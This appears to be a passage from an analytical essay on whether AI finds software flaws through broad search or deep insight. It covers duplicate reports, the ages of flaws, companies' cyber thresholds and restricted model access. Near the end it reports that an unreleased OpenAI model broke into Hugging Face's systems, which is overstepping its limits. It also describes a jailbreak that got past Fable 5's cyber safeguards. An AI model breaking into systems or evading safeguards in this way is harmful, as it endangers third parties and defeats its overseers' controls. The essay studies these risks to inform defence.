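In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov, one of the five auditors, says he had found two flaws of the same class in the same part of PHP by reading the code himself, without AI. The auditors could reliably trigger a crash and suspected a more serious problem, but they reported it as a way to knock a server offline. Their test machines used a common setup that hides the more serious damage. After PHP2Shell became public, Kirov went back to the 2024 test case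 and found that small changes to it and a different server setup would produce the serious version.

Humans were therefore able to find the defect. Five people spent 57 days on the audit, at most a little over one expert-year, and they were also examining other parts of PHP. They missed the attack that the defect allowed. Kirov attributes this to the lack of an exploit developer's "reflex" to ask what a crash leaves behind. Exploit developers are people, so this explanation suggests that finding the attack took broad search, or at least a different human specialist, rather than deep insight. However, Kirov already knew of the attack when making this judgement, and also thinks that the obvious follow-up in 2024 would have produced the same harmless-looking crash. Kirov works for Tolmo, which sells AI security agents.

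Who found PHP2Shell first depends on what counts as a find. People had noticed the defect by 2024, but the 2026 teams showed that an attacker could use it to take over a server. The Foundation also had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but says the full impact became clear only with the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz. Researchers who count collisions without first defining a find could therefore credit an earlier find to the 2024 auditors, the Mythos scan or neither.

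### The few numbers available

The closest thing to a published count of duplicates comes from PHP's security team. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) says that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't describe a vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced. Daubois doesn't break down the 106 by reason. If each published vulnerability came from one report, duplicates could make up anywhere from none to 88% of these 121 reports. The team also had a backlog it hadn't yet processed.

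Other figures measure volume rather than duplication. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a 334% increase in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks. It also notes that the curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Many reports in such a flood are wrong, and two reports of the same nonexistent flaw aren't a collision. Mozilla's total of security fixes for April, which Pesoli and colleagues use, counts each repaired bug once, however many people reported it.

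There is better evidence on what happens when many more people search for flaws, but it predates AI tools. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of bounty programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the number of people looking for flaws rose sharply. Valid duplicates increased disproportionately. We would expect this from broad search, because a duplicate requires two people to find the same flaw. Doubling the number of searchers roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, so it should produce about four times as many duplicates, as long as most flaws still have no more than one finder.

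Slower repairs would also increase duplicates, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix in 2026, so slower repairs probably aren't the main reason for what maintainers are seeing. But bounty rules have changed a lot. GitHub began requiring a working demonstration in May, one platform limits newcomers to one report a day, and another takes a deposit for each submission. HackerOne's Node.js programme stopped accepting reports from new researchers without a track record. These rules keep out some real duplicates along with the junk, so even if a programme published its duplicate rates for 2025 and 2026, they would cover different groups of reporters.

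### What each type of collision can show

Even a precise duplicate rate would say little about human ability without information on who the finders were.

| First finder | Second finder | What the collision shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | The two systems can find some of the same flaws | Whether people could find them |
| AI | A person without AI | The flaw was within human reach | How many of the AI's other finds were too |
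| A person who kept it secret | AI | The AI can find some flaws that people find | Whether it also finds flaws that people can't |

Most of the duplicate reports that kernel maintainers see probably come from AI systems finding the same flaws, since Torvalds attributes the duplication to people using the same tools. These duplicates would be just as common if no human could have found the flaws, so they don't help to show whether AI finds flaws through broad search or deep insight. They do matter a great deal to a maintainer judging whether an undisclosed flaw will stay secret.

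When a person working without AI finds a flaw that an AI also found, it shows that humans could find that flaw. This is much stronger evidence than an engineer's opinion that an expert could have found it, because the person searched without knowing the answer. If no human rediscovers a flaw, that is far weaker evidence that humans could not find it. For a flaw that takes ten expert-years to find on average, two experts reading the right code full-time during a three-month embargo would have only about a 5% chance of finding it.

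An intelligence agency with a stockpile of secret flaws could privately run an AI system on the same programs and count how many of those flaws it found. If the system found 60 of 100, it would have covered 60% of that part of what people can find. The agency would learn how long its secrets were likely to last, but the test wouldn't show whether people could have found the system's other discoveries.

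PHP2Shell comes closest to this type of collision. Quarkslab's public report had the relevant pages blanked out, and the identification number for the more serious of Kirov's two flaws was still unpublished in October 2026. In 2026, teams found a closely related defect that people had known about privately for two years. But it isn't clear how much of the work AI did. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits Calif's result to a new group of researchers and "a fresh sprinkling of AI". If a person chooses the target, asks a model to explain a function and writes the attack by hand, the finding doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table.

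Most records don't contain enough information to try. The Linux kernel requires reports to include the affected versions, a description, a way to reproduce the bug and the conditions that trigger it. Daubois asks PHP's reporters for much the same, plus the impact. Neither list includes the name of the model. The kernel's rule also gives reporters who want an embargo a reason to hide their use of AI, because they are more likely to get one if they don't mention it. The records also leave out bugs that attackers find, because attackers don't report them.

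### Shared models, hints and published fixes

Many duplicates have a common cause, so they are poor evidence of separate discoveries. Suppose 50 groups run the same new model on the kernel in the month after the model's release, and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. On average, five groups will find it, about six days apart, and the chance of at least two reports is 97%. We should therefore expect near-simultaneous duplicates when many people start the same search with the same tool, and we can't infer from them how long an expert would have taken to find the flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that repeated runs of one model overlap heavily, so a high duplicate rate between two strangers may mean only that they used the same model.

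Kroah-Hartman suggested that language models learn from the bugs they report and pass them on to later users. This could happen over months if a developer trains a new model on users' conversations, but it can't explain two reports on the same day, since a model doesn't retrain between users' runs. Hints and public fixes are more likely causes. A fix shows where the mistake was, and a model that reads a project's recent changes may report a flaw as new when someone has just repaired it, or find an unrepaired copy elsewhere.

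Duplicate reports from people using the same model support short embargoes as strongly as independent ones do, because an attacker can rent that model, type the same prompt and find the flaw before the fix is out. But these duplicates make estimates of how many flaws exist, or how hard they are to find, less reliable. For those estimates, an evaluator should count everyone who used one model as a single finder and leave out reports that followed a hint or a public fix.

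### A study that holds back a random sample

A study of whether people could find the flaws that AI finds would need to count how many of them people also find without AI. Researchers would take a random sample of an AI system's confirmed finds, report each one to the maintainers, and keep the details secret for the normal disclosure period, commonly 90 days. They would ask anyone else who reported one of these flaws in that time which tools they had used and whether they had seen a hint or a related fix, and would count only the finds made without AI.

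At the pre-AI rate, a flaw has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days, so the study would need about 207 flaws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rediscovery. Cryptographic fingerprints like those Anthropic published would prove that the AI found a flaw first.

Zero human reports could also mean that no humans were looking. Many researchers now use AI, so people may be doing less searching without it. To check, the study could also track flaws that people had found in the same programs without AI. If nobody rediscovered those either, the lack of human reports would be little evidence that humans couldn't find the flaws AI found.

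If people rarely rediscover the flaws that the AI found, that wouldn't prove the AI has deep insight, because a system that only searches more would also find many flaws that are hard for people. The researchers could learn more by recording how easily the AI found each flaw. For example, they could follow 200 flaws that it finds in most runs and 200 that it finds in only one run out of many. If people rediscover 16 of the first group and 2 of the second, the same flaws are easy for both people and the AI, as expected if the AI only searches more. If people rediscover about 3 of each, how easily the AI finds a flaw has little to do with how easily people do, and some of its finds may depend on an ability that experts lack.

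No one should delay a repair for this study. The researchers can keep details secret only while the maintainers prepare a fix, and would have to end the secrecy early if attacks began, as they did with PHP2Shell. Because some flaws would then be in the study for a week and others for three months, the researchers could add up the time each flaw was open to rediscovery. Five hundred flaws with an average of 40 days each come to about 55 flaw-years, in which the old rate would produce about three rediscoveries.

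The Linux kernel would be a poor place to run the study. Its rule makes AI-found flaws public from the start, and it normally delays finished fixes for other flaws by no more than seven days. At the old rate, researchers would need about 2,700 flaws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one rediscovery in a seven-day window.

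## How long flaws survive, and what finding an old one shows

The TCP flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had been in the code for 27 years. To judge whether its age shows that people could not have found it, we need to know how often people found very old flaws before AI, and how closely anyone had looked at the code in those 27 years. Researchers have been measuring the ages of flaws for two decades, but hardly anyone has measured how much attention the code received.

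### How researchers date a flaw

Large projects keep their code in a version control system such as git, which records the date of every change. To date a flaw, a researcher starts from the change that repaired it and uses git to find the earlier change that last touched each repaired line. The flaw's lifetime is the time between the change that introduced it and the one that repaired it.

This often gives the wrong date. The last person to change a line may only have renamed a variable, years after someone else made the mistake. Many repairs just add a missing check, so there is no faulty line to trace, and the researcher has to guess from the surrounding lines. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, tested several methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or researchers had already recorded. The true average lifetime was 1,248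 days. A method that takes the most recent date among the repaired lines gave an average 347 days too short. Their own method, which averages the candidate dates and gives more weight to changes that touched more of the repaired lines, gave an average 117 days too long. Its errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so it is unreliable for any single flaw. For the average of 100 flaws, they estimated a margin of error of about 176 days.

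Even with perfect records, researchers have to decide when a flaw's lifetime starts. The FFmpeg flaw is 23 years old if we count from the original mistake and 16 if we count from the reorganisation that made it dangerous. One Linux kernel flaw entered the code in 2015, was removed in a cleanup about a year later, returned six months after that, and was removed for good within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period, including the gap. Other studies count from the release date of the oldest version recorded as affected, which can make flaws look younger than they are because people often test only recent versions.

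### The flaws nobody has found yet

A study can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody has found, so it leaves out the longest ones. Suppose a program starts with 200 flaws and, with the attention it gets, 100 take an average of 5 years to find and the other 100 take an average of 100 years. After ten years, people will have found about 86 of the easier flaws and 10 of the harder ones. They will have found these 96 at an average age of 3.6 years, but the average for all 200 is 52.5 years.

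In this example, the harder flaws that people found took 20 times as long to find as the easier ones, but were 4.9 years old on average, compared with 3.4. No flaw in a ten-year-old program can be more than ten years old, so a flaw's age there is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

The ages of discovered flaws also rise as software gets older, even if the people searching don't change. Among Linux kernel flaws with recorded origins, the average lifetime of those fixed rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaw lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code.

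### Whether searching uses up the supply

If people had already found nearly all the flaws they could in an old program, any flaw that AI then found there would probably be one they could not find. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such depletion in a public database as of May 2003. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, the rate at which people found flaws did not clearly fall as each release aged. Pooling 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerates depletion gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion.

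Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and dated the flaws by reading the old code. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the version released at the start. It took at least 2.6 years for half of these 87 to be reported. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added Firefox from 2011, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time.

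None of this proves that people were running out of flaws, because reports also fall when people search less. Rescorla acknowledges that he couldn't measure effort, as do Ozment and Schechter. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Having more fixers may lead to more flaws being found, or the reverse, but either way a count of reports is a poor measure of how many flaws remain. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release in 2026, which is further evidence of this, although some of those flaws may be in code written after 2020.

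### Very old flaws before AI

Alexopoulos and colleagues also estimated lifetimes for more than 5,400 flaws in 11 open-source projects, all of which people or conventional tools had found before language models could do such work. These are the figures for seven of the projects and for all the flaws together:

| Project | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
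| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All flaws | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Averages depend heavily on which projects a study includes. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, reports only that half of the flaws it examined stayed unfixed for more than a year.

About 6% of the flaws in the 11 projects, or over 300, had lasted more than 11.5 years. Half of the flaws in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, had lasted nearly nine years or more. Rescorla mentions flaws in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, that dated from the original SSH source code and had survived audits by the OpenSSH team before people eventually found them.

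The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if a flaw had the same chance of being discovered each year. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, the oldest of 1,000 flaws would typically be about 31 years old, provided the software had existed that long. This figure is rough because the distribution fits less well at the longest lifetimes. Still, anyone who collects thousands of flaws will have a very old one to publicise, even if the finder has no special ability.

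Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in how long different types of flaw, subtle or simple, last within a project. The age of the code seems to matter more. In the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied, at least 61% of the lines were unchanged since 1998, and almost the same share of reported flaws dated from then.

### Ages in the 2026 records

The best recent evidence comes from Lbath and colleagues, who analysed 304,028 entries from 2018 to October 2026 in the CVE List, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number. They counted 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026.

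For each flaw whose origin they could date, Lbath and colleagues measured the time from the release that introduced it to its repair. They counted the flaws that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high in severity. From July to October 2026, people reported such flaws 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. This held for the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases.

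Most of the tenfold rise in old flaws followed the overall rise in reports, so it does not by itself show that AI has reached parts of the code that people could not. The share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The following numbers show how the count can rise tenfold while the share grows so little. Only the shares rated severe are real, and the rest are invented for illustration.

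| | 2025 | Late 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated flaws reported per month | 1,000 | 3,500 | 3.5 times |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% | 56% | 1.2 times |
| Share of those at least ten years old | 15% | 22% | 1.5 times |
| Old, severe flaws per month | 69 | 431 | 6.2 times |

If the share of old flaws had stayed at 15%, there would still have been 294 old, severe flaws a month, more than four times as many as before. The rise in that share accounts for the other 137.

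The share of flaws over ten years old may have grown partly because software is getting older. If kernel flaws now last six or seven years on average, and that average is still rising by 155 days a year as it did earlier, the share would grow by about two percentage points a year without any AI.

Broad search could also raise the share of finds that are old. Suppose that people find 85 newer flaws and 15 old ones a month, from a stock of 2,000 newer flaws and 15,000 old ones that are much harder to find. If everyone then searches four times as hard, the old share is still 15% at first, because every flaw has become four times as likely to be found. But searchers now find the newer flaws faster than programmers add them, so fewer are left to find. After four months, about 22% of the finds are old. Extra effort could therefore produce a shift about as large as the one Lbath and colleagues measured,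 even without deep insight.

The measurement has serious gaps. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most flaws in the kernel records but of only 2% to 3% of those in other records. Those few may be unusual, since people may be more likely to work out and publish a flaw's age when it is impressively old. Some recent kernel records don't have severity ratings yet. Few records name the tool that found the flaw. An AI system was named in 268 records in all of 2025 and in 2,290 between January and October 2026. This rise accounts for only about 4% of the total increase. AI's true share is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

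Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, but they are assuming that flaws are sparse. Lbath and colleagues have so far seen no sign that flaws are running out in the code they could date.

### Age multiplied by attention

The detection-rate model shows what is missing from the argument about 27 years. Let r be the rate at which experts find a flaw per expert-year, and let a be the number of expert-years they spend on the relevant code each year. The chance that the flaw survives for T years is

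exp(−r a T)

Age appears only as part of the product aT, the total attention. If attention changes over time, we add it up year by year.

Take the easy flaw from earlier, which costs ten expert-years to find on average, and the hard one, which costs a thousand. If a flaw is equally likely to be either at the start, its survival changes the odds as follows:

| Age | Expert-years of attention per year | Total attention | Odds that the flaw is hard |
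|---|---|---|---|
| 27 years | 0.01 (about two working days) | 0.27 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 27 years | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 27 years | 1 | 27 | 14 to 1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 30 | 19 to 1 |

Surviving for three years in code that ten experts study full-time is better evidence that a flaw is hard to find than surviving for 27 years in a file that someone glances at twice a year.

### The OpenSSL flaws of January 2026

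On 27 January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, announced 12 flaws, all of which AISLE's AI system had found. The maintainers rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Three dated from between 1998 and 2000. One of these is older than OpenSSL, which inherited it from SSLeay, a library that Eric Young wrote in the 1990s.

OpenSSL protects a large part of the internet's traffic, but it got very uneven attention, so surviving there for 25 to 27 years is a less severe test than it sounds. Attention rose after the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014. By the end of 2016 OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

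Suppose the code around a flaw from 1998 got a tenth of an expert-year of attention annually until 2014 and a full expert-year annually after that. By 2026 the total would be about 14 expert-years, and the odds that the flaw is hard would be about 4 to 1. If we assumed a full expert-year in every year since 1998, the flaw would be just as old, but the total would be 28 expert-years and the odds would be 16 to 1.

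Some parts of a library also get more attention than others. The 12 flaws are in the code for QUIC and TLS 1.3, two modern protocols for encrypted connections, and in the code for older formats that store keys and signed messages. The three oldest must be outside the QUIC and TLS 1.3 code, because neither protocol existed in 2000. Reviewers who worry about attacks over the network may well have spent less time on the older parts.

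An outside researcher reported one of the 12 flaws 33 days after AISLE did. If that researcher worked without AI, a human could find the flaw, and the report is better evidence about human ability than the ages of the other 11 are.

### Measuring attention

Nobody keeps a log of the hours that experts spend reading each file, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes.

Past audits are the best of these when the auditors publish how many people worked for how long and on which files, but an audit can't find a flaw that was introduced after it. OpenBSD's developers carried out an extensive audit before version 2.2 and repaired many flaws without announcing them. The TCP code with the 27-year-old flaw was added in 1998, after that audit. But the developers kept reviewing their code, and people found ten other flaws in the same networking directory during the period covered by Ozment and Schechter's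 study. People were examining that part of the system, so the TCP flaw's survival is more meaningful than its age alone would suggest.

Fuzzers also examine code, and fuzzing coverage records which lines they have run. If no fuzzer ever ran a line, years of fuzzing the program did not test that line for flaws. Even when a fuzzer runs a line, it may never try the input that triggers the flaw, as happened with the FFmpeg flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory flaws, the type that fuzzers are best at finding.

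A bounty's size roughly limits the effort it can pay for. Schechter argued that the price of a flaw in an open market would approximate the cost of the labour needed to find one. The curl project paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws between 2019 and early 2026, or about $1,100 each. If a year of an expert's work costs $240,000, $1,100 pays for about one day. A curl flaw that nobody reported in those years may therefore take a week to find. Some people search for reputation or out of curiosity, so the payments understate the total effort.

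Repairs and other edits nearby show that somebody at least opened the file. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how often programmers revise code, on the assumption that someone can notice an obvious flaw when any part of its file changes, but a well-hidden one only when its own line does. The share that they have revised after n versions is roughly

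A(1 − exp(−λn))

where A is the share that they will ever revise and λ sets the pace. For Firefox's C++ code, the fitted values imply that after ten versions programmers have changed about 83% of the files but only 24% of the lines. For its JavaScript, A is 32% for lines, so about two thirds of the lines would never change. An edit is a crude sign of attention, since people can read a line closely without changing it or change it without thinking about security.

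Lohn concludes that the longer a flaw has been in the code, the more likely it is to stay there, because the remaining old lines are mostly ones that nobody revises. Older flaws therefore tend to be in code that gets less attention. An evaluator who multiplies a flaw's age by the average attention its program received will usually get too high a figure for the oldest flaws.

A fairer comparison would match each AI-found flaw with flaws that people found without AI in the same file and the same year. The matched flaws would have received similar attention, at least from anyone who read the whole file. If the AI-found flaws were still much older, that would suggest AI finds flaws that readers of that file tend to miss. If the ages were similar, the very old AI finds would mostly reflect old code and a large number of finds.

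## What the measurements imply for claims of dangerous capability

A company that thinks its model is dangerous in the hands of attackers may delay it, sell it only to selected customers, or block some of its abilities. The case for doing so usually combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Measurement that would support it | Measurement people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
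| The model finds more flaws per dollar | Cost per confirmed flaw, including failed runs and checking, next to another finder's cost on the same targets | The number of flaws found, or the price of the one successful run |
| It finds flaws no human could | A long, recorded search of the same code by experts who missed them | The age of the flaws, or years of fuzzing |
| It lets non-experts find serious flaws | A trial in which beginners search the same targets with and without it | Finds by experts who used it |
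| Restricting it buys time | The delay before other models find the same flaws, and the share repaired by then | The size of its lead on the day of its announcement |

By itself, the count of 271 Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found doesn't establish any of these claims.

### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on which abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. The High level, which is close to a definition of dangerous broad search, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

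OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems (those with added layers of protection) and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

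Neither condition requires flaws that a human could not have found. A zero-day only has to be unknown to the maintainers, so a system that searches cheaply enough could meet the first condition without deep insight. The word "novel" in the second condition comes closer to requiring this, but a new combination of familiar techniques would presumably count as novel.

OpenAI has applied the Critical rating to one line of models so far. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it, and two days later it released the model with added safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

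Most of the evidence is about building attacks. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that asks models to attack known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI repeated the test with 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program much more often than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text, and it also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into two attacks. One could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and the other could give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

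These results are strong evidence of severity. They don't show how Astra compares with people, because no human experts searched the same programs on a known budget. *Path to Astra* also doesn't report how many attempts failed in the expert-led tests or what the experts contributed. Their contribution matters for a threshold that requires the model to work without human help.

An outside test provides better evidence of autonomy. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two versions of Astra broke into the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. The test also measures the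 ability to break into a network, which takes many skills besides finding flaws in source code.

Anthropic takes a different approach under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of which took effect in February. Attacks on computer systems were not among the policy's four threat models and had no threshold in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside blog's reading of a company report. Anthropic therefore had no formal cyber threshold when it limited Mythos Preview to partners. In June it released a similar model, Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that hand cybersecurity questions to another model. It offered the same model with fewer safeguards under the Mythos name, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

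Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. As of September 2025, a model reached the cyber level if it helped with high-impact attacks enough that the additional expected harm would be severe. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, in some areas.

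So none of the three companies' definitions of dangerous capability requires deep insight. OpenAI's levels depend on scale, autonomy and how hard the target is to attack, and Google DeepMind's depend on the expected harm. OpenAI's wording may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release.

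### Why broad search may be dangerous enough

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, or a few that work together, while defenders have to repair them all. Suppose a program has 200 such flaws, each of which would take human experts 1,000 expert-years to find on average. Searching for a particular one would be unrealistic, but an attacker can use whichever turns up first. Finding the first of the 200 would take about five expert-years, or $1.2 million at $240,000 a year. If AI did the same search for a hundredth of the price, it would cost $12,000. Far more groups could then afford the search, even though the AI in this example has no ability that experts lack.

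OpenAI made a similar point in December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It said its models were working on their own for longer, which made brute-force attacks, the simplest form of broad search, easier to carry out. Its models' best score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

Even if a flaw is cheap to find, turning it into an attack can still be expensive. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list on which Crowdfense, a company that buys attack tools, offered $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone and up to $3 million for Chrome. Those prices were for reliable, exclusive attacks that work on current devices, and such an attack may need several flaws and a lot of engineering. Attackers also don't always need a software flaw. In 2025 the telecoms company Verizon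 found that 20% of the breaches it studied began with one and 22% with stolen passwords or other credentials. A tenfold fall in the cost of finding flaws would therefore probably not mean ten times as many break-ins. But the argument about engineering has weakened since Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May 2026, because Astra can now do much of that work too.

Easier search should also bring in more finders. The CVE List of disclosed flaws credited 10,326 distinct finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the 2026 credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%.

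These figures suggest that people who had never reported a flaw can now find one, but they don't show that beginners can, because a first-time finder may be an engineer with twenty years' experience. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and the records that credit an AI system come from just a few dozen organisations each quarter. Nobody knows how many of the new finders used AI.

A trial could directly measure how much AI helps beginners. Researchers could ask 100 programmers with no security training to examine the same ten programs for a day, and give half of them an AI system. If 2 of the 50 without AI found a serious flaw and 20 of the 50 with it did, AI would clearly have made a difference. The journalist who found a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours shows that a beginner with AI can succeed, but we can't estimate how often beginners would succeed from one case.

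The additional people finding flaws include defenders. Records that vendors and projects issued for flaws in their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. The records don't include flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

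### Where deep insight would still matter

Even if broad search is dangerous, which targets are safe also depends on whether AI has deep insight. People have already removed most of the flaws that are easy to find in phones, browsers and major operating systems. If each further batch takes about ten times as much effort to find as the last, as with fuzzing, broad search becomes very laborious there. A system with deep insight could keep finding flaws with ordinary effort, so the best-defended targets would lose most of the protection that years of auditing gave them.

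The difference also matters to defenders who have only ordinary tools. Suppose an attacker's model finds a certain flaw in one run out of ten, and the defender's older model finds it in one run out of a thousand. For a 95% chance of finding it, the attacker needs 29 runs and the defender about 3,000. At $20 a run, that is $580 for the attacker and $60,000 for the defender. A large company could pay this and repair the flaw first, but a volunteer project probably couldn't. If the older model has no chance of finding the flaw, more runs won't help, and the defender needs access to the better model.

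The answer also affects whether defenders can ever finish. If AI finds the same flaws as people, only faster, every repair removes a flaw that somebody else could have found, and the next one is harder for everyone to find. If each new model adds an insight that earlier ones lacked, it may expose many flaws that earlier searches never reached, and defenders would have to start again with each release.

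The Firefox results fit either account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox months after Mythos Preview had found its 271. The newer model may be able to find flaws that the older one can't, or the older one may just have needed more runs. Researchers could test this by running Mythos Preview several thousand more times on the files that contained the 81.

### What restricted access can buy

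If AI's only advantage is that it searches more, anyone can replace a restricted model with a weaker one and more money. Restricting the model then only raises the price of finding flaws. Suppose the restricted model does ten times as much searching per dollar as the best public one, and the price of search halves every six months. Attackers with public models would reach the same cost after about 20 months, and a rich attacker could pay the higher price now. Repairs that partners make in the meantime are useful immediately, because attackers can already find the same flaws at that higher price.

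If the model's advantage is deep insight, others cannot match it by spending more money. Nobody without access to the restricted model can find the flaws that require it until another developer builds a model with the same ability, and then the protection ends abruptly. Restricting access is therefore more effective while it lasts than it would be if the model only found the same flaws faster, and early repairs mainly protect against later models.

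In both cases the time gained depends on how quickly other models improve. The most important ones for this are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers can't withdraw access or enforce safeguards. Lbath and colleagues collected several estimates of how far they trail the leading closed models:

| What the estimate compares | Delay for open-weight models |
|---|---|
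| First documented discovery of real flaws without human help, most reports correct | 10 months |
| The same, with reports as accurate as an expert's | 14 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Estimates by the AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| US government assessment of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model | about 4 months |

The first two figures are upper limits, because somebody may have used an open-weight model this way earlier without publishing the result. GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, but the test measured building attacks from known flaws, not finding new ones.

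The delay may be longer for the hardest searches. In May 2026, Mythos Preview showed expert accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. By early November, six months later, Lbath and colleagues had found no open-weight or generally available system that had done the same. Deep insight would matter most in these searches, so it would be wrong to assume that a four-month lag on a benchmark applies to them.

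OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage. How much the window helps depends on how much defenders repair while it lasts. By early November, maintainers had fixed 464 of 1,871 flaws (25%) that Anthropic had reported after an outside firm reviewed them, and 165 of 3,216 (5%) that it had sent directly. Some of the reports may be minor or wrong, and maintainers were also slow with bulk reports before AI. Chrome, by contrast, took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix reports that credited an AI system. Extra months therefore help a well-staffed vendor much more than a small project that can't keep up with its reports.

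An episode in June 2026 showed how little agreement there is on what restricting a model prevents. According to Riegler and colleagues, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood that the order was a response to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. This one essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards.

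Anthropic then proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of such jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. This is a sensible test for restrictions in general, because it measures what a restricted model adds to what attackers already have. The test needs a stated budget, since a "reasonable time" could mean ten runs of the public tool or ten thousand. Because a good harness can make a weak model far more capable, restricting one model leaves part of the danger in place.

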